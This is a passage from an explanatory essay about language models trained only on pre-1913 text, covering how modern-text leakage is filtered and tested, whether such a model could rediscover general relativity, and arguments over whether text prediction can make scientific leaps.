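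Levine and colleagues built a classifier that checks short sequences of words in each document for signs that the document is too recent. Some signs are ambiguous. For example, a filter can't reject every document that mentions "President Roosevelt", because the name could refer to Theodore Roosevelt, who was president from 1901 to 1909. Luo and colleagues instead wrote rules to remove known sources of modern text, such as library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses. They also built TypewriterLM's tokenizer from the old texts alone, to keep modern words out of its vocabulary.

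Researchers can also check for leakage after training. Luo and colleagues ask a model whether it knows about an event and what year the event happened. They use 1,744 events that a modern model can describe and date correctly. They count right answers about events before the cutoff as knowledge and those about later events as leakage. The test based on verb tenses can estimate a model's cutoff, but it would probably miss a few stray documents from after that date.

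Post-training can also introduce modern material. Levine and colleagues began with question-and-answer pairs from old books such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had Claude grade talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this makes talkie's behaviour less authentic. After the grading stage, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in numbered lists like those in modern web articles. Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, in which every answer in the training examples uses only words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

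Leakage undermines tests of facts more than tests of methods. One leaked sentence can reveal who was president in 1936, but a model would need many examples to learn Python. The programming test is therefore more trustworthy than any test of whether talkie can forecast an election.

### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis regards this as a test for artificial general intelligence.

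Existing vintage models are probably too weak for it. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. There was no sign of the larger model by September. The talkie website still described it as a plan, and *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion-parameter version of talkie among the largest historical models. A suitable model would also need to read German, because Einstein published in German, but talkie and TypewriterLM both learned from English text.

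Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried a smaller version of the test with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"; Zhang, 2026) summarises a *Nature* report on his work. Hla hoped the model would produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He gave it observations that physicists had already made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which led to general relativity.

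In one answer about the photoelectric effect, the model described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets of energy. But it mostly failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics books without connecting the observations to one another.

Even the success is hard to interpret. Books from before 1900 discuss at length Isaac Newton's theory that light consists of particles, so the model may have been repeating an old idea. Hla also relied on knowledge that nobody had in 1900. He chose the photoelectric effect because he knew that it had turned out to matter, and someone who knows the right answer can pick out the one promising sentence among many useless ones.

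### Can a text predictor make the leap?

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that a language model could not have made Einstein's discovery. Zahavy disputes the view that scientific discovery is a form of data compression, the search for a short rule that accounts for the observations.

When Einstein began work on gravity in 1907, Newton's theory already accounted for almost everything. Experimenters eventually confirmed to one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally, whatever their mass. The only known anomaly was a slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. The shift is 43 arcseconds per century, during which Mercury travels about 538 million arcseconds around the sun. A model trained to predict such observations would have had almost no loss left to remove, so training would not have pushed it towards a new theory.

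Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly have derived general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but could not have come up with them. The most important assumption was that gravity and acceleration have the same effects. Einstein reached it by imagining what someone falling off a roof would experience. Philosophers use the term "abduction" for this kind of inference, from a puzzling case to a new explanation. In Zahavy's view, abduction in physics requires a sense of how the physical world behaves, which text cannot provide. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds where they can try things out.

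If Zahavy is right about which step was hardest, 1911 is too late a cutoff, because Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent and the training text would include it. The model would still have to work out that gravity is a curvature of space and time, which Einstein began to do in 1912, but a cutoff of 1906 would test Zahavy's claim better.

Zahavy's point about the missing error signal applies to a model that predicts the positions of planets. A language model instead predicts what physicists write, and by 1911 they had written about a serious conflict. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, but Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity does not allow any influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could find this contradiction in the literature. But training to predict the literature would reward a model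 for describing the contradiction rather than resolving it. At most, this training could have given the model the concepts it needed to look for an answer.

The claim about physical experience has less support. Einstein's recollections are evidence of how he found the idea, but they don't rule out other ways of finding it. Zahavy also cites the orbit predictor that never learned Newton's law, but that network was trained only on coordinates, with no physics text.

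Mathematics provides the best evidence against a general limit. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Zhang, Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiment, called this a genuine conceptual advance. The system introduced small new abstractions as well as searching through possibilities, although it also relied on ideas from existing papers. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) mentions two more results to which AI models contributed. One is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about when a mapping defined by polynomials can be reversed. The other is a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow that breaks down after a finite time.

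Zahavy limits his proposal about simulated worlds to the physical sciences, but he says every field needs leaps of this kind. If so, the Erdős result counts against his claim that language models can't make them. It doesn't settle whether a model could make the leap to relativity, because Erdős had already asked the question, while few physicists in 1907 thought Newton's theory of gravity needed replacing.

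Mathematicians can also check a proof without waiting for an experiment, which matters because a model that proposes new ideas will often be wrong. Uzunoglu and colleagues express this as a ratio. Suppose a model proposes statements that its training text makes plausible but does not settle, and that on average each has a probability γ of being true. Then

expected discoveries / expected errors = γ / (1 − γ).

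If one in ten of a model's new claims is true, the model makes nine errors for every discovery. A system that can check proofs can discard the nine false claims. A model trained on text up to 1911 could have checked that its theory of gravity explained Mercury's orbit, but it could not have checked its prediction of how much the sun bends starlight, because astronomers did not measure that until 1919.

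The AI systems behind the mathematical results of 2026 were trained with rewards as well as on predicting text, and that text included modern mathematics. They can also try many approaches before they answer, so their discoveries are weak evidence of what prediction alone can achieve. To separate the effect of rewards from that of prediction, researchers could train a vintage model with similar rewards, using only problems from before its cutoff, and compare it with its base model on a discovery made after the cutoff.
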